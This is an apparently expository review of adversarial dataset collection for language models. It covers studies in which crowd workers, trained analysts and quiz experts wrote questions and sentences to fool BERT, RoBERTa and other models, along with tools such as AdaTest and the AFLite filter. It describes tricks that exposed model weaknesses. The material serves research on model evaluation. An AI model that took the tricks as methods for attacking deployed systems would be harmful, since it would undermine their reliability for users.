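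"When" questions became rarer because people trying to fool BERT wrote fewer of them, and the ones they did write seldom fooled it. This is probably because BERT was good at finding dates in a passage, and writers who noticed this asked other kinds of questions. In Adversarial NLI, however, dates and numbers often fooled the models. The tasks differ, since copying a date from the text is much easier than working out whether a statement about someone's age follows from it.

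The researchers also sorted 100 questions from each dataset by type. Questions that needed numerical reasoning made up 7 of the standard questions, 18 of the random attempts against BERT and 11 of those that fooled it. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that writers asked more numerical questions because BERT was bad at them. But if BERT had been unusually bad at them, they should have been more common among the successes than among the attempts, and they were less common. Writers may instead have expected a program to fail at arithmetic in prose. With samples this small, the drop from 18 to 11 could be chance. In the ELECTRA datasets, numerical questions were no more common among the attempts than among the standard questions (10 standard, 9 random and 8 fooling).

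A few writers ignored the instructions and asked about the passage as a piece of text. One asked for the number that was one digit less than the largest number in the passage. Validation removed most of these questions, but some are still in the data.

The published examples show a subtler change in wording. A standard question asks which company released the album *The Dark Side of the Moon*, and the passage gives the answer in almost the same words. A question that BERT got wrong asks where the "workers" of an Indian stock exchange will come from, while the passage mentions its "staff", so a reader only has to know that the two words mean the same thing to answer it.

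### Adversaries of increasing strength

Bartolo and colleagues had already studied how the adversary model affects what people write. They collected 12,000 questions against each of three models, 36,000 in total, now known as AdversarialQA. The models were BiDAF (a 2017 network that predates BERT), BERT and RoBERTa. All three were trained on SQuAD, a large dataset of questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages without a model in the loop. BiDAF was the weakest, with an exact-match score of 65.5% on SQuAD's development questions, compared with 82.7% for BERT and 86.9% for RoBERTa.

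Bartolo and colleagues judged the model's answer by its word overlap with the writer's answer. The score was twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers, and the model won if it scored above 40%. If the writer marks "New York" and the model answers "New York City", the score is 80% and the model wins. If the writer marks one word and the model returns six words that include it, the score is 29% and the model loses, although many readers would accept its answer. Kaushik and colleagues used the same threshold.

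Writers kept trying until they beat the model, and only successful questions entered the dataset.

| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Mean time per task of up to five questions | 552 s | 722 s | 686 s |
| Questions that at least one of three validators answered as the writer did | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Human word-overlap score on the test set | 78.5% | 76.9% | 73.7% |

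Writers who completed all five questions took a little under two minutes per question against BiDAF and well over two minutes against BERT or RoBERTa. RoBERTa was slightly harder to beat than BERT, but tasks against it took slightly less time, so time is only a rough guide to a model's strength.

Questions that beat stronger models were also harder for people, even after Bartolo and colleagues removed every test question that none of the three validators could answer. So the question writers were partly using difficulties that people and models share, such as long chains of reasoning or unclear answers. Only the development and test sets were checked this way. If the training questions are similar, between 12% and 17% of them have answers that no validator would have matched, and the share rises with the strength of the adversary. Some of these are probably valid questions that three hurried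 people got wrong.

Bartolo and colleagues also tested how many of the errors were specific to one training run. They retrained each adversary on the same data, with a different random starting point and the examples in a different order. By design, the original BERT had failed every test question written against it. The retrained copies answered 18.9% of those questions correctly on average, and the figures for RoBERTa and BiDAF were 16.1% and 11.6%. Up to about a fifth of the recorded errors were therefore specific to one run, and the rest recurred after retraining.

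### How the questions changed with the adversary

In a sample of SQuAD questions, 57% used nearly the same words as the part of the passage containing the answer, compared with only 8% of the questions that beat BiDAF. To beat BiDAF, writers relied more on paraphrase and on facts from outside the passage. For example, one passage lists the cast of the film *Stormy Monday*, including Sting, and the question asks which musician appeared in it. The reader has to know that Sting is a musician. Questions that required outside facts or several steps to answer became more common as the adversary became stronger.

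The instructions told writers to avoid words from the passage, which may explain some of the difference from SQuAD, although SQuAD's writers got similar advice. The instructions cannot explain differences between the three new datasets, because they were the same for all three. The clearest difference is in the number of comparison questions, such as which of two people won an election earlier. These made up 11 of 100 sampled questions written against BiDAF, but only 1 against BERT and 3 against RoBERTa.

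The models' scores on DROP, which consists largely of comparisons, fit this pattern. After training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, BiDAF had a word-overlap score of 8.6%, compared with 28.9% for BERT and 39.4% for RoBERTa. Writers seem to have found a real weakness in BiDAF and largely stopped using it when they faced models that didn't have it. If they had been following fixed habits, the share of comparisons should have stayed about the same.

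Other content carried over from one adversary to the next. The table gives RoBERTa's word-overlap scores after training on 10,000 questions of each kind.

| RoBERTa's training questions | SQuAD | Natural Questions | Questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (no model) | 82.8 | 62.8 | 22.1 |
| Fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 66.9 | 39.9 |
| Fooled BERT | 75.1 | 63.6 | 38.8 |
| Fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 61.6 | 41.0 |

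When RoBERTa was trained on questions that had fooled BiDAF, it answered questions that had fooled RoBERTa almost as well as when it was trained on other questions of that kind. Most of what a model could learn from RoBERTa's errors could therefore also be learned from questions written to fool a much weaker model. One explanation is that the three models shared many weaknesses. Another is that the question writers, who came from the same pool of workers and followed the same instructions, shared a style of trick question that a model can learn. The experiment changed which model the writers tried to fool but not the kind of writer, so it supports both explanations.

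RoBERTa did worse on ordinary questions when it was trained on questions written against a stronger adversary. Its score on SQuAD fell by nearly 11 points between the top and bottom rows, and its score on Natural Questions fell by more than five between the second row and the last. When the training data also included all of SQuAD, the loss on SQuAD disappeared, and the model scored between 86.5 and 86.7 whichever adversarial dataset the researchers added, compared with 86.3 for SQuAD alone.

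BiDAF learned almost nothing from the questions it had answered wrong. After training on 10,000 of them, it answered 5.3% of new questions of the same kind exactly right, and its word-overlap score on SQuAD was 20.9%, compared with 54.3% after training on the same number of SQuAD questions. BERT and RoBERTa improved greatly after training on the same questions BiDAF had used. So when training doesn't help, the cause can be the model rather than the questions.

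### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Neither study repeatedly updated its adversary on the new questions, the step that is supposed to push writers towards new kinds of error. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make this feasible, they used only ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects such as yellow fever, the childhood of the physicist Michael Faraday and a home-made squirrel cage. The task was natural language inference (NLI) with two labels, which marked whether or not a hypothesis definitely followed from the paragraph.

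They collected data in three ways at once, with no worker allowed to take part in more than one:

- One group of writers saw no model.
- A second faced a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout (the static model).
- A third faced the same model at first, but the researchers retrained it after every round on everything that group had written (the dynamic model).

Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 in total. Validation was stricter than in the other two studies. A hypothesis stayed in the data only if three validators agreed on its label or, failing that, four out of five did. After validation, each group had between 6,900 and 7,700 hypotheses left.

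The static model provides a control that Adversarial NLI lacked. Writers fooled it at a roughly constant rate over the 20 rounds, while the rate against the dynamic model fell. If the writers had become tired or more skilful, both rates would have changed. The fall is therefore good evidence that retraining made the dynamic model harder to fool, at least on paragraphs for which it had seen hundreds of examples.

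For the final test, three of the researchers wrote 680 new hypotheses about the same ten paragraphs and five other specialists wrote 320, all without a model. Crowd workers then labelled each hypothesis, and the researchers removed 21 on which too few workers agreed with the experts. Individual workers were right 93.2% of the time on the rest.

The model trained on the dynamic group's data reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, or about 16 per 100 hypotheses compared with about 21. The model trained on the static group's data scored in between, and all three differences are larger than chance would normally produce. Standard data had been the best of the three for the first four rounds, but its advantage disappeared as the datasets grew.

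Dynamic examples cost about twice as much as standard ones. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value in the long run, because accuracy levelled off early with standard data.

Some of the benefit was specific to RoBERTa. When the researchers trained ALBERT on the same three datasets, it scored 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with static and 85.8% with dynamic. Dynamic data still gave the highest score, but its advantage over standard data was 2.7 points, about half its advantage with RoBERTa.

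### Whether the adversarial hypotheses were more varied

Wallace and colleagues attribute the result to the content of the data, which they describe as more diverse, more complex and less affected by artifacts. For most of these measures, they compared equal numbers of hypotheses from each group.

| | No model | Static model | Dynamic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
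| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other hypothesis | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy of a hypothesis-only model | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share of the more common label | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |

The evidence for greater complexity is the most convincing. In the last round, a writer with no model submitted the statement that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, which the paragraph says outright. A writer who faced the dynamic model submitted "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts," which the model got wrong. The reader has to infer this from the paragraph's mention that Faraday's father was one of ten children. The dynamic group's sentences also became steadily more complex in grammar over the 20 rounds, while the other two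 groups' sentences hardly changed.

The gain in variety is smaller than it looks, because the dynamic group's hypotheses were 20% longer, and longer texts contain more different words even when the writer's range is the same. The number of different words rose by about 8% and that of different pairs by 10%, which the greater length alone could explain. The similarity score, which depends less directly on the amount of text, improved only slightly for the dynamic group and not at all for the static one.

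The drop in artifacts also needs an adjustment, because the more common label made up a larger share of the standard data. The hypothesis-only model's accuracy exceeded that label's share by 16.9 points on the standard data, 13.0 on the static data and 15.1 on the dynamic data. Adversarial writing left somewhat fewer artifacts, but most remained after 20 rounds.

Models tend to assume that a hypothesis follows from a paragraph when the paragraph contains more than 90% of the hypothesis's words. In a separate check, such hypotheses did follow in 54.2% of cases in the standard data and 47.3% in the dynamic data, so the dynamic data gave slightly less support to that shortcut.

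### Why the studies seem to disagree

Kaushik and colleagues found that training on adversarial data usually made models worse on outside tests, while Wallace and colleagues found that it made them better on a test made by experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of rounds of data collection. In their experiment, models trained on standard data did better for the first four rounds, so a study that stopped after one could have missed the later reversal.

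This explanation does not fully account for the static group's results. The group's writers attacked an unchanging model for 20 rounds, in effect one very long round of the kind Kaushik and colleagues ran, and their data still ended up outperforming standard data. Retraining the adversary increased this advantage but was not needed to produce it.

The number of examples per passage probably matters more. Kaushik and colleagues had the larger training sets, but their 11,330 questions that fooled BERT came from 3,412 passages, or about three per passage. Wallace and colleagues had about 690 dynamic hypotheses per paragraph. After a few hundred standard hypotheses about Faraday's childhood, most of the obvious statements have probably already appeared, and only writers who need to beat a model have a reason to look for others. With only three questions per passage, the obvious ones are still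 new, and a model that will be tested on ordinary questions benefits from training on them.

The choice of test explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. The experts wrote about the same ten paragraphs that the crowd workers had used. When Wallace and colleagues tested their three final models on part of MNLI and on HANS, a test that catches models relying on word overlap, the advantage disappeared, and all three did about as well as the model they had started from. So neither study found a general benefit on text from elsewhere. Kaushik and colleagues found a loss where Wallace and colleagues found no change, perhaps because the models in the Wallace study had already learned from three large NLI datasets and a few thousand more examples could not change them much.

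The results of Bartolo and colleagues fall between the two. Models trained on questions that fooled BiDAF did better on Natural Questions than models trained on SQuAD, which seems to contradict Kaushik and colleagues. But SQuAD was an older dataset collected by other researchers, whereas Kaushik and colleagues collected their standard questions as part of the same experiment, so their comparison is fairer. BiDAF was also a much weaker adversary than BERT, and the advantage over SQuAD nearly disappears when BERT replaces it.

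Training RoBERTa on questions from the later of the two question-answering studies helped it answer questions from the earlier one, even though the writers in the two studies worked from different passages and against models with different training. Both groups of writers may have found lasting weaknesses in the models. Or they may have arrived at the same tricks, since both groups were experienced workers on the same platform who highlighted answers in a passage and were paid to beat an AI. The lack of improvement on most ordinary tests fits the second explanation better.

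The experts' test in the 20-round study provides counterevidence, because nobody wrote it to fool a model. Data from crowd workers who faced an adversary covered the experts' concerns better than data from standard writers. But the experts had loosely based their test on the categories that Williams and colleagues drew from Adversarial NLI, so it may favour the kinds of inference that adversarial writers tend to use. And since experts wrote every item, the test can show only that the crowd found much of what experts consider important, not that it found anything they had missed.

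## Experiments that change who writes and what help they get

The experiments that compared writing with and without an adversary model all used crowd workers, so their results could not separate a model's weaknesses from crowd workers' habits. If the errors found depend on who is searching, specialists or people with better tools should find different ones. Two projects replaced crowd workers with specialists, but neither had a comparison group of ordinary writers. Three others compared ways of working by giving some writers a real sentence to edit or suggestions from a language model.

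### Trained analysts and hate speech

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, describe the hate speech project that ran on Dynabench. They trained 20 annotators, who worked flexible hours over four months and produced about 10,000 entries in each of four rounds. The adversary was always a RoBERTa model, which the researchers retrained after each round. The analysts' instructions also changed:

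- In round 1, they invented whatever they thought would fool the model.
- In round 2, they worked from a list of 22 known model weaknesses that the researchers had taken from earlier studies.
- In round 3, they looked for real hateful posts online and adapted them.
- In round 4, they did the same, but each analyst concentrated on hatred of one group.

From round 2 on, the analysts created half of the entries by minimally editing existing ones to flip their labels. For instance, changing the target from "black people" to "the local council" can turn hate speech into an ordinary complaint. The analysts made these edits without seeing the model's answers.

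The model's error rate fell from 54.7% in round 1 to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three rounds. Vidgen and colleagues think the model improved more than these figures suggest, because the analysts became more skilful. But the edits may also have lowered the error rate, because an analyst who gets no feedback cannot keep revising until the model fails.

The analysts formed habits despite their training. In round 2, some wrote many sentences of the form "[group] are [negative attribute]" and changed only the group, partly to cover more groups and partly to raise their success rate. The researchers banned these templates. The model also scored substantially lower on text from analysts whose work was missing from its training data, so the researchers drew about half of each test set from such analysts.

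The analysts also did not concentrate on the model's worst weakness. Entries that praised hateful people, groups or events fooled it 55.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% for threats and 28.3% for direct insults. Yet only 207 of the roughly 15,000 hateful entries with a recorded type were of this kind, and about two thirds were insults. Taking ideas from real posts did change the mix. Subtle or implied abuse rose from 15% of hateful entries in round 2 to 29% in round 4, after the analysts had started using such posts. Labels became more debatable at the same time, and agreement between validators (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.82 to 0.52.

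The project's best result is on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short items that other researchers designed from earlier studies and interviews with 21 people at non-governmental organisations. Its 29 tests cover different forms of hate and harmless sentences that resemble them. The project's first model scored 60% and its last scored 95%, although the last model's separate scores of 95% on hateful items and 93% on harmless ones imply an overall score closer to 94%. The best of four systems that HateCheck's designers tested scored 77%.

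HateCheck was not fully independent of the project, because the list of weaknesses used in round 2 included many of the same ones that HateCheck tests. But this overlap cannot explain most of the gain. Before any analyst had seen the list, the model trained on round 1 data already scored 91% on hateful items and 67% on harmless ones, or about 84% overall. That model did worse than its predecessor on harmless items. Its successors' rise from 67% to 93% on those items came only after the researchers had introduced both the list and the minimal edits, so either could be responsible. Nobody collected a similar number of entries without an adversary, so some of the improvement may come from having 41,255 carefully labelled new examples, regardless of how the analysts wrote them.

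### Quiz writers who could see the model's evidence

Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, recruited 115 people from the Quizbowl community, who write and answer questions for academic competitions. A Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues ordered from hard to easy, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The writers produced 1,213 questions, most against a search engine that matched words with old quiz material and the rest against a neural network.

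As they typed, the writers saw the system's top five guesses, the point at which it first gave the right answer, and highlights on the words that had most influenced the guess. In one example, a question about Brahms mentions Karl Ferdinand Pohl, whose name appears on the composer's Wikipedia page, and the system answers correctly almost at once. When the writer instead describes Pohl as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, the system guesses Chopin. Later the writer gives the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" in German, and the system again fails to answer correctly.

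The questions written to fool models were no harder for people. In a test with 60 of them and 60 from a national high school championship, experienced players answered 89.7% of the new questions and 84.2% of the championship questions correctly, a difference that could be due to chance. They also answered the new questions earlier, with 41.6% of the text still unread, compared with 28.3% for the championship questions. They were much harder for models. A neural network that no writer had targeted scored 54.1% on ordinary questions and 32.4% on those written to fool the search engine. In a live match on such questions, a strong human team beat the leading Quizbowl system 300–30. The same system had beaten a comparable team 475–200 on ordinary questions.

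The evidence panel influenced what people wrote. The search engine relies on exact words, and questions written against it shared fewer names with earlier questions about the same answer (an average overlap of 0.35, compared with 0.46 for ordinary questions). Questions written against the neural network had a near-normal overlap of 0.44 and posed little difficulty for the search engine.

One writer was also surprised to learn from the panel that Kraków becoming a free city was a standard clue for the Congress of Vienna. The system recognised it immediately because other people had used it before. The model exposed a blind spot in a human expert, the reverse of what adversarial collection is meant to do.

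Wallace and colleagues sorted 100 of the questions by what made them difficult. Rewording accounted for 38%, multi-step reasoning for 25% and clues the models had never seen for 26%, with some questions in more than one group. Unseen clues reveal gaps in the training data, which are less interesting than failures of reasoning. The new questions were also 20% shorter than ordinary ones and contained fewer names, so the models had less information to use. Every writer used the panel, so the results cannot separate its effect from that of the writers' expertise.

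### Editing a real sentence

In the sentiment project on Dynabench, crowd workers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that labels sentences as positive, negative or neutral. Potts, Geiger and colleagues (2020), in *DynaSent*, first tested two methods in a small pilot. Some workers received a sentence from a Yelp review to edit as much as they liked, and others wrote one from scratch.

The edited sentences were longer, closer in length to real review sentences, and much more varied in vocabulary. To keep the extra length from inflating the vocabulary result, Potts and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 sentences from each group, took five words from each sentence, and counted the different words. This is a fairer measure than the raw word counts in the 20-round experiment.

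Workers who wrote sentences from scratch repeated themselves. Many found they could fool the model by reporting someone else's opinion and then denying it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong." Dozens of sentences use this trick, and individual workers reused others. The researchers stopped asking for sentences written from scratch in the main collection and kept the ones they already had out of the development and test sets.

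Some of the added variety comes from the Yelp reviewers, since a lightly edited sentence keeps most of its original words. The pilot also measured variety in wording, not in the kinds of error found. At least one tactic, mixing praise with complaint, remained common in the full round, where most workers had a sentence to edit. Validators judged 18% of the round's training sentences to be mixed, compared with 4% of those that the researchers had taken directly from Yelp. The model could not answer "mixed", so these sentences, which are left out of the test set, revealed a limit of the label scheme.

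### Suggestions from a question generator

Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, ran a larger and better controlled comparison. They randomly assigned crowd workers to 20 versions of a question-writing task and collected 2,000 validated questions for each. Workers read a Wikipedia passage, marked an answer and wrote a question. In 18 versions, they could also press a button to get a question from a generator, the language model BART, and then use, edit or ignore it.

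The researchers varied the generator's training data and the order in which it offered questions. It could start with the questions it rated most likely, those the adversary model answered worst, or those about which the adversary was least confident. In six versions, it also suggested the answer. The adversary was an ELECTRA model trained on earlier adversarial questions, so it was hard to fool.

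The table shows six of the versions. For the last column, the researchers trained a new model on each set of questions and averaged its word-overlap scores on 12 existing question-answering datasets.

| Workers' task and help | Median seconds per question | Questions that fooled the model | Score on outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing, no suggestions | 57.2 | 0.63% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary writing, likeliest suggestions | 37.5 | 0.62% | 53.6 |
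| Ordinary writing, suggestions the adversary answered worst | 55.6 | 4.02% | 54.3 |
| Trying to fool the model, no suggestions | 61.5 | 1.86% | 58.8 |
| Trying to fool the model, likeliest suggestions and answers | 38.5 | 5.63% | 55.9 |
| Trying to fool the model, worst-answered suggestions and answers | 44.2 | 9.46% | 55.2 |

Suggestions made the search for errors much more productive. The version that saved the most time in adversarial writing (37%) was not the one with the highest fooling rate (9.53%). Workers in the last row were 28% faster than unassisted writers with the same goal and fooled the model five times as often. In the third row, workers with no reason to fool the model did so more than twice as often as unassisted workers who were trying to. Choosing the right starting point therefore mattered more than whether the writer was trying to fool the model.

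Bartolo and colleagues treat the fooling rate as a sign of how diverse the questions are, but this is weak evidence because a writer who repeats one successful trick will have a high rate and very little variety. The outside datasets give a better, though still indirect, indication. All 15 versions that combined suggestions with an adversary scored between 54.5 and 58.4 on them, below unassisted adversarial writing. When the researchers added 2,000 ordinary questions to each training set, 13 of the 15 still scored lower. Every comparison uses the same sample of unassisted questions, so a lucky sample could produce this pattern. Even so, there is no sign that fooling the model more often made the data more useful on other kinds of text.

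Unassisted adversarial writing also outperformed ordinary writing on these datasets by nearly seven points, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had found that it did worse. Their results were worst when they kept only the questions that fooled the model. Here the researchers also kept the questions that failed to fool the model, which made up about 98% of the data.

### A language model that proposes the tests

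In AdaTest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) describe in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, a language model does most of the writing. The user starts with a few test sentences on a topic. GPT-3 receives about seven of them, chosen partly because the model under test failed them or came close to failing, and proposes many similar ones. The software runs the proposals through the model under test and shows the user the most likely failures first. The user accepts the valid tests, which then guide the next batch.

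In one session, the user started with "This is not good", which a commercial sentiment classifier correctly rated negative. After several batches, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier rated positive with 94% confidence.

Ten people with a background in machine learning tested models with both AdaTest and CheckList, an earlier tool in which users write the tests themselves and use templates to produce variations. They had eight minutes for each combination of tool, topic and model, and used the tools in random order. After the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates, participants had found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList.

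A second study had 24 participants in the United States with no technical background, half progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that a widely used moderation model would label toxic. With AdaTest, they found about ten times as many per minute as with a tool similar to Dynabench. But everyone used the Dynabench-like tool first, so practice may account for part of the difference.

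Both studies count failures rather than kinds of failure. AdaTest is designed to search near sentences that have already failed or almost failed, so it could produce a high count of failures that are much alike. Ribeiro and Lundberg report that the experts explored a much wider variety of behaviour with AdaTest than with CheckList, but describe this as a qualitative observation.

The second study also tested whether it matters who writes. Each participant wrote statements for their own political side, then wrote as someone from the other side. Six other people judged whether they could see themselves posting the statements written for their side. They accepted statements about twice as often when the writer shared their politics. Six judges are few, but every participant wrote for both sides, so differences in general skill cannot explain the result. People were much better at finding errors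 that would affect their own group than at imagining errors that would affect another group.

### Whether suggestions widen the search

A suggestion can widen the search by leading a writer to try something new, but it can also replace the writer's ideas with what the generator learned from its training data. The question-writing experiment shows clear signs of the second effect. A model trained on unassisted adversarial questions scored 34.2 on the older test set of questions that had fooled BERT. When writers had help from a generator trained on SQuAD, which was written without an adversary, all three versions scored lower, at 27.7 to 31.1. When the generator was trained on AdversarialQA, the collection that includes that test set, all six versions scored higher, at 34.9 to 40.3. Scores on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa follow the same pattern. The generator's training data affected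 how well models trained on the workers' questions performed, even though workers requested fewer than one suggestion per question on average.

The higher scores are weak evidence of new discoveries, because the AdversarialQA generator was trained on earlier crowd workers' questions and exposed new workers to the same tricks.

In a follow-up study of AdaTest, *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at how people use the tool's suggestions. They expected the original tool's suggestions to lack diversity because language models do not represent the full variety of the real world. They added a box where users could request particular kinds of test, with templates based on how experts had searched. Six employees of a technology company each used the new version for half an hour, three to test a commercial sentiment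 classifier and three to test a question-answering bot.

About 80% of the failures in the first task and 64% in the second came from the language model's proposals. No one worked without the tool, so these figures measure how much people relied on it but not what it added. The session records, however, include cases where it helped. At the start, participants used whatever was familiar or close at hand, and one asked arithmetic questions because a children's maths textbook was lying nearby. Later, while investigating one kind of failure, a participant noticed among the proposals that the bot sometimes just repeated the question as its answer, and started a new category for this. The two participants who created the most categories both relied heavily on the proposals.

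The tool could also reinforce a user's assumptions. One participant suspected that the sentiment classifier was biased against Mormons and asked for sentences that showed such bias, but not for unbiased sentences about Mormons. Without those, the results could not show whether the classifier was reacting to the group or to the hostile wording. Two others ignored arithmetic questions that the bot answered correctly. When a user tests only one side of a hypothesis, a generator that follows instructions supplies more evidence for that side.

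In the second task, the bot ran on GPT-3, the same model that generated the suggested questions. The suggestions could still expose the bot's errors, because a model can generate a question that it answers incorrectly. For example, one suggestion was about the legal drinking age in Texas, and the participant saw that the bot's answer was wrong. But a failure stays hidden if GPT-3 rarely generates the kind of question that would reveal it and the user doesn't think of one either, or if the user believes the bot's false answer. The participants also decided for themselves what counted as a failure, and no validators checked their decisions. The recorded failures include the bot's answer that the best band is "probably Radiohead", which many people would consider reasonable.

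To find out whether suggestions reveal new kinds of failure, researchers would need to compare people alone, a model alone, and people with a model, giving each the same amount of time and having the same validators sort what each found. Neither the question-writing experiment nor the AdaTest follow-up included a model working alone. Both used generators from 2019 and 2020, and newer models may offer a wider range of suggestions. But a generator with a wider range would still not be independent of the model under test if both had learned from much the same text.

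## Whether examples that fool one model test other models

Researchers build an adversarial test set from the failures of one or a few models, then mostly use it to test others. An example that fools only the model used to build the set reveals a quirk of that model, while one that also fools many models of different design may reveal a shared blind spot or have a wrong label. Testing more models helps identify the quirks, but telling a shared blind spot from a wrong label also requires people who can answer the question.

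In the randomized question-answering study, questions that had fooled BERT were also hard for other models, but so were ordinary questions about the same passages. Adversarial NLI allows a more detailed comparison because writers tried to fool BERT in round 1 and RoBERTa in rounds 2 and 3.

### Cross-model scores in Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues report that BERT and XLNet outperformed RoBERTa on the rounds collected against RoBERTa, and infer that the three models have different weaknesses. But their BERT and XLNet models had trained on all three rounds, while the RoBERTa models were the adversaries used during collection, which had not yet trained on the round being tested. The table shows accuracy on each round's test set, where guessing gives about 33%, and on the ordinary NLI dataset MNLI.

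| Model and training data | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI and MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa: SNLI and MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
| BERT: with round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 86.3% |
| RoBERTa: with FEVER and round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 90.9% |
| BERT: with rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 86.3% |
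| RoBERTa: with FEVER and rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 91.0% |
| BERT: with FEVER and all rounds | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| RoBERTa: with FEVER and all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |
| XLNet: with FEVER and all rounds | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |

With the same training, RoBERTa matches BERT on rounds 2 and 3 and scores slightly below XLNet. On MNLI, it beats BERT by five points and XLNet by more than one, so having been the model annotators tried to fool still seems to lower its scores slightly on these rounds.

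The effect is clearer before the models have trained on the round they are tested on. On round 3, BERT scores 33.4% after training on the first two rounds, while a RoBERTa model with nearly the same training scores 20.4%. The equivalent scores on round 2 are 32.6% and 19.3%. In both rounds RoBERTa scores about 13 points lower than BERT, which is normally the weaker model, so that part of RoBERTa's failure is specific to it.

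Examples written to fool BERT or RoBERTa are also hard for the other model. BERT gets about 86% of MNLI right but does no better than guessing on examples written to fool RoBERTa. RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MNLI, gets 91% of MNLI right but only 48% of the round 1 examples that fooled BERT. Some of this difficulty may come from the long Wikipedia passages rather than from the attempt to fool a model. Nobody collected hypotheses about the same passages that were written without trying to fool a model, so we can't separate the two causes.

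In rounds 2 and 3, each attempt went to a randomly chosen copy of RoBERTa, and the adversary's accuracy on the resulting examples was about 20%, well below chance. If the writers had found errors peculiar to single copies, the other copies would have answered many of these examples correctly. Nie and colleagues take the low accuracy as evidence that the writers had found weaknesses of RoBERTa models in general.

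### How AFLite filters a test set

Two adversaries are too few to show how much the choice of adversary matters, and paying people to write a new dataset against each of a dozen more would be very expensive. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, by Jason Phang, Angelica Chen, William Huang and Samuel Bowman, therefore mainly uses AFLite, an algorithm that filters existing examples. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced AFLite in *WinoGrande* as a way to remove annotation artifacts from a large dataset with little computation. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, argue that it can remove artifacts nobody has identified, whereas earlier methods targeted known ones.

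On MNLI, Phang and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Train the adversary model on a tenth of the training examples and set those aside. Use the trained model to turn every other example into a list of numbers, the model's internal representation of it.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers to predict the label from these numbers, each on a different random selection of 50,000 training examples.
3. Give every example a predictability score, which is the share of classifiers that label it correctly. Classifiers that had the example in their own training data do not count.
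4. Remove every test example with a score of 0.75 or more. Remove training examples that reach the same threshold too, starting with the highest scores, up to a limit of 10,000.
5. Train new classifiers on the remaining training examples and repeat. Stop when a pass removes fewer than 10,000 training examples or when the training set has shrunk to a chosen size.

A test example is removed if at least 48 of the 64 classifiers label it correctly; otherwise it stays for the next pass. The original algorithm filtered a whole dataset before anyone set aside a test set. Phang and colleagues changed it so that the classifiers never train on test examples.

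### Eighteen adversaries and four datasets

They applied the filter to MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary. On the full MNLI test, the weakest model scored 60.2% and the strongest, a version of DeBERTa, scored 90.8%. They then tested separately trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered test.

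Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, and stronger adversaries made them even harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa. In most cases, the first pass removed more than half of the examples. Filtering removed less of the easy material from Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, and most models stayed far above chance on them.

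The ranking of the models changed with the adversary on all four datasets. Stronger models still tended to rank higher on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, but strong adversaries greatly distorted the ranking on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered data may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining examples may be so hard that most models are close to guessing. Scores on MNLI and SNLI fell between 35% and 45%, close enough that a few lucky answers can move a model several places.

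When the adversary used to filter a test was the same pretrained model as the one being evaluated, that model almost always fell several places in the ranking. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. No model rose, although some should have if the changes in order were pure noise. The evaluated model and the adversary were trained on the task separately, so the penalty must come from what they share, their design and pretraining.

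The filter also favoured examples on which people disagree. Five crowd workers had labelled each test example in MNLI and SNLI, and the datasets kept only those on which at least three agreed, so agreement could not fall below 60%. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full MNLI test set and 73.2% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary. On the examples removed in the first pass, it was about 91% whichever model did the filtering.

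The examples that were hard for every model had doubtful labels more often than usual, so a hard example may not reveal a shared blind spot. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more labels for them and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers divide, instead of counting only the majority label as correct.

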